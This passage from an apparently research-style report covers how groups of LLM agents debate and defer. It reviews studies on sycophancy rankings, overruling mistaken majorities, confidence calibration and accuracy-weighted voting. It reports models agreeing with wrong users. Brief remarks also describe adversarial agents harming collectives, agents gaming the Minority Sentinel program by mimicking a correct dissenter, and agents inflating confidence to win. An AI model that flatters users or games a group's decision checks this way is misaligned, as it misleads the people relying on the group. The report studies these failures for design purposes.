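Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, ranked six small and medium-sized models by sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They measured how often each model endorsed a user's wrong answer when it would have chosen differently on its own. The six models then discussed new questions over five rounds. In each round, every model stated in one word whether the user was correct, and from the second round on it saw its peers' latest answers. Some groups also saw a label for each peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".

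The labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points, and by 14 points on 15 subjects not used in the ranking. Llama 3.2 3B improved most, by 22 points.

Influence also shifted, but not simply toward the best model. Llama 3.1 8B's average share of the influence on its five peers' changes of answer fell from 20% to 15%, while Qwen2.5 3B's rose from 18% to 22% (calculated from the researchers' detailed figures). Qwen2.5 32B almost never gave in to a wrong user when tested alone, but its share stayed at about 20%, an equal share among five peers.

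The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the user was always wrong, so an agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. The text explaining the labels also mentioned the user's "incorrect stance", which could have made agents more suspicious of the user regardless of the ranking. Random rankings generally reduced sycophancy too, though by less than real ones. Including users who were right would show whether the labels improve judgment or just encourage disagreement.

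When the rankings were random, accuracy rose for some models and subjects and fell for others. Results were also mixed when the researchers ranked the models by accuracy but kept the sycophancy labels. They did not test a reversed ranking, which would show how much a bad ranking can reduce accuracy.

The earlier group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 illustrates how good a ranking needs to be. If the group always follows the top-ranked agent, and the ranking puts the best agent first with probability r, the group's accuracy is 0.9r + 0.6(1 − r). That beats the 79.2% from a simple majority vote only if r is above 0.64. A random ranking gives 70%.

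Unearned labels can do more harm than good. Guerra and colleagues measured how strongly answers endorsed falsehoods, on a scale from 0 to 1. An authority label raised the average from 0.255 to 0.397 when all the peers were wrong, but made almost no difference when all of them were right. Qu and colleagues recommend giving an agent extra weight only when there is evidence to justify it, such as its past reliability at the task.

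Agents may be able to judge that evidence themselves. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tests whether models can identify the most reliable of four peers from past interactions. Most models did so more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen models scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% by chance.

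An agent with a good record can still have bad intentions. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, more capable adversaries did more harm, even when there were only one or two.

### Overruling a mistaken majority

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, trained a program to decide when a group should adopt a lone dissenter's answer. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. After the debate, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those.

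The program uses 22 features of each debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position, whether it offered new arguments and how often other agents endorsed each side. It is a set of decision trees, not a language model, although GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by assessing the arguments. The table compares it with other ways of settling the splits:

| Method | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Net gain (points) |
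|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |
| Perfect choice | 175 | 0 | +10.0 |

When Minority Sentinel overruled a majority, it was right 81% of the time. It overruled the majority in under 2% of the splits where the dissenter was wrong, but this caution meant that it sided with only 22% of the correct dissenters. GPT-4o sided with 40% of them but did more harm than good, which He and colleagues attribute to blind spots it shares with the debaters.

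The gain may be smaller in practice. The program overruled a majority only when its confidence passed a cutoff, and the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With a strict enough cutoff, the program overrules almost nobody, so the best cutoff was unlikely to look harmful on any benchmark. With one cutoff for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.1 points.

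An agent could also manipulate the program by deliberately behaving like a correct dissenter. In six of the nine false alarms, the majority had argued reasonably for the right answer, but the dissenter behaved much like a correct one, for instance by holding its position or adding arguments that seemed independent.

Designers can also ask agents to disagree more, but this may change only what the agents write. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, agents strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile, yet they seldom changed their choices. Making only the stronger agent less agreeable can help, but designers have to know which agent is stronger.

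### Asking agents how confident they are

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that an agent is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi had GPT-4o-mini debate either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4 on four benchmarks. The agents attached a score from 0 to 100 to each answer. For the calibrated version, the researchers used separate questions to fit a curve that converts an agent's raw scores into its actual chance of being right. These are the average accuracies over the eight combinations of partner and benchmark (calculated from their results):

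| Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Better of the two models, alone | 72.0% |
| Debate without confidence | 72.7% |
| Debate with stated confidence | 75.1% |
| Debate with calibrated confidence | 76.3% |

Part of the gain comes from a different way of breaking ties. When the two agents still disagreed, the researchers picked an answer at random in debates without confidence and took the more confident agent's answer in the others.

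But confidence scores also helped the agents themselves. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 70B answered 82.0% of questions correctly on its own. After it debated GPT-4o-mini, the accuracy of its own answers fell to 76.7% without confidence scores but rose to 83.1% with calibrated ones. The scores seem to have stopped the weaker model from talking Llama out of correct answers.

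Confidence was a better guide to which agent was correct before debate than after it. Lin and Hooi counted how often the correct agent was the more confident one when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU, basing confidence on the probability each model assigned to its answer. With raw scores, the correct agent was more confident in 60.8% of disagreements before the debate, but in only 27.3% of those that remained after one round. Calibrating the scores raised these figures to 66.8% and 57.5%.

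In newer tests by Hao and colleagues, agents claimed almost complete certainty both when they were right and when they were wrong, so their raw confidence was a poor guide to which agent to follow. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to train agents to report calibrated confidence scores and to make good use of the scores they receive.

Calibration can correct an agent that always exaggerates, but not one that exaggerates only when it wants to win.

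### Collecting first answers independently

Independent first answers keep an expert's view from disappearing before anyone hears it, as happened in the debate about the machine key. The procedure takes four steps:

1. Each agent receives the question and answers without seeing any other answer.
2. Software stores the answers, so agents can't revise them later.
3. The agents read one another's answers and discuss them.
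4. The group, or whoever uses its answer, compares the final answer with the stored ones and checks why any agent changed its mind.

Some evidence supports relying on these first answers. In the comparison of debate and voting described earlier, a vote on first answers did at least as well on average as the best debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own answers in isolation than when they took part in unguided debate.

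Neither result isolates the benefit of having agents answer independently before they debate, because both compare discussion with no discussion. A direct test would have the same agents hold the same kind of debate under two conditions: one where they all give their first answers independently, and one where each agent reads the earlier agents' answers before giving its own.

Agents that answer separately can still make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examines the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and finds that they often err on the same cases. The procedure also doesn't indicate which stored answer to prefer, so the group still needs a way to weigh them.

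### Weighting votes by accuracy

A voting rule can give the best agent more influence without any agent having to defer. In the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best agent is right 80% of the time when both others vote against it (the probability that it alone is right is 0.144, compared with 0.036 that it alone is wrong).

The log-odds rule from the start of the report gives the same result by addition. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives it by taking the logarithm of the ratio between those two chances, which splits into one weight per agent, ln(p/(1 − p)). The best agent's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two agents' combined weight of 0.81 by 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4. Outvoting the best agent would take six agents with accuracy 0.6. If all the agents are equally accurate, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, as *Beyond Majority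 Voting* (2025) shows.

With more than two possible answers, agreement between weaker agents counts for more, because two agents that err independently are less likely to choose the same wrong answer. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) gives the weight as ln(pm/(1 − p)), where m is one less than the number of answers under consideration. If all ten options on a multiple-choice question are under consideration, m is 9 and the weights are 4.39, 2.60 and 2.60, so the two weaker agents together now outvote the best one. The formula assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options, which would not hold if one wrong option were especially tempting.

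The rule also assumes that the group knows each agent's accuracy. Small errors in these estimates may not matter. On a yes-or-no question, the best agent outvotes the other two as long as the group estimates that agent's accuracy at above about 69%. But if the group mistakes one of the weaker agents for the best, the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* estimates reliability without an answer key, which helps where nobody can grade past work. But any method that infers accuracy from agreement can overrate agents that make the same errors.

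Finally, the rule assumes that agents err independently. Two agents with accuracy 0.8 have a combined weight of 2.77 and should outvote one agent with accuracy 0.9. If one of the two copies the other, they provide only one agent's evidence, with a weight of 1.39, and the more accurate agent should win.

### Testing whom a group follows

Designers can use a swap test to find out what drives deference in a particular group:

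1. Collect disagreements from the group's own work where the right answer is known. For each one, save a message that supports the right answer and one that supports a wrong answer.
2. Show both messages to an agent and record which answer it adopts.
3. Repeat this with the same two messages in the opposite order, then with their titles exchanged, and then with the names of the models that supposedly wrote them exchanged.
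4. Run the whole test on every model in the group, because models differ in what sways them.

The titles and model names should carry no information about which message is right, like the source labels that Bajaj and Tiganj used. Any preference for one label is then a response to the label alone. Here are invented results for one agent that always adopts one of the two answers:

| Feature of a message | Adopted with the feature | Adopted without it | Difference (points) |
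|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the right answer | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Comes first | 55% | 45% | 10 |
| Has the title "team leader" | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| Names the stronger model | 52% | 48% | 4 |

This agent responds more to a title than to whether the answer is right, so the designers should remove titles before trying anything more complicated. An agent that ignored all labels would do well on this test, but it might also ignore a real expert. A second version of the test should therefore include a record showing that one source is usually right, to measure whether the agent gives that source more weight.

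The last step is to compare influence with accuracy in the group's ordinary discussions. If an agent was right in 70% of its disagreements but the group adopted its answer in only 40%, it has too little influence. The comparison shows whether influence matches accuracy, and the swaps help explain any mismatch.

### Long and open-ended work

The studies discussed here tested these remedies on short questions with known answers, mostly in groups of two to six agents and over a few rounds. None shows that any of the remedies keeps influence with the most competent agents over days of open-ended work.

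Longer projects create problems that these tests leave out. An agent may be good at one part of a project and poor at the next, so an early ranking can become misleading. Agents also need to know who owns a file or has promised to do a task, which makes it hard to hide identities. First answers are independent only until the agents start sharing work. Many decisions also have no answer key for measuring an agent's accuracy.

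Agents would also have to decide when to check a colleague's work rather than accept or reject it outright. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that even reliable work may need checking if an error would have serious consequences, while checking unreliable work helps little if the result can't change the decision.

The twelve-hour forum projects would be a practical place to start testing, because a scoring program already shows which agents' solutions work. Researchers could give some teams an accurate record of each member's results, give others a scrambled one, and see whose suggestions the agents follow as the work changes.
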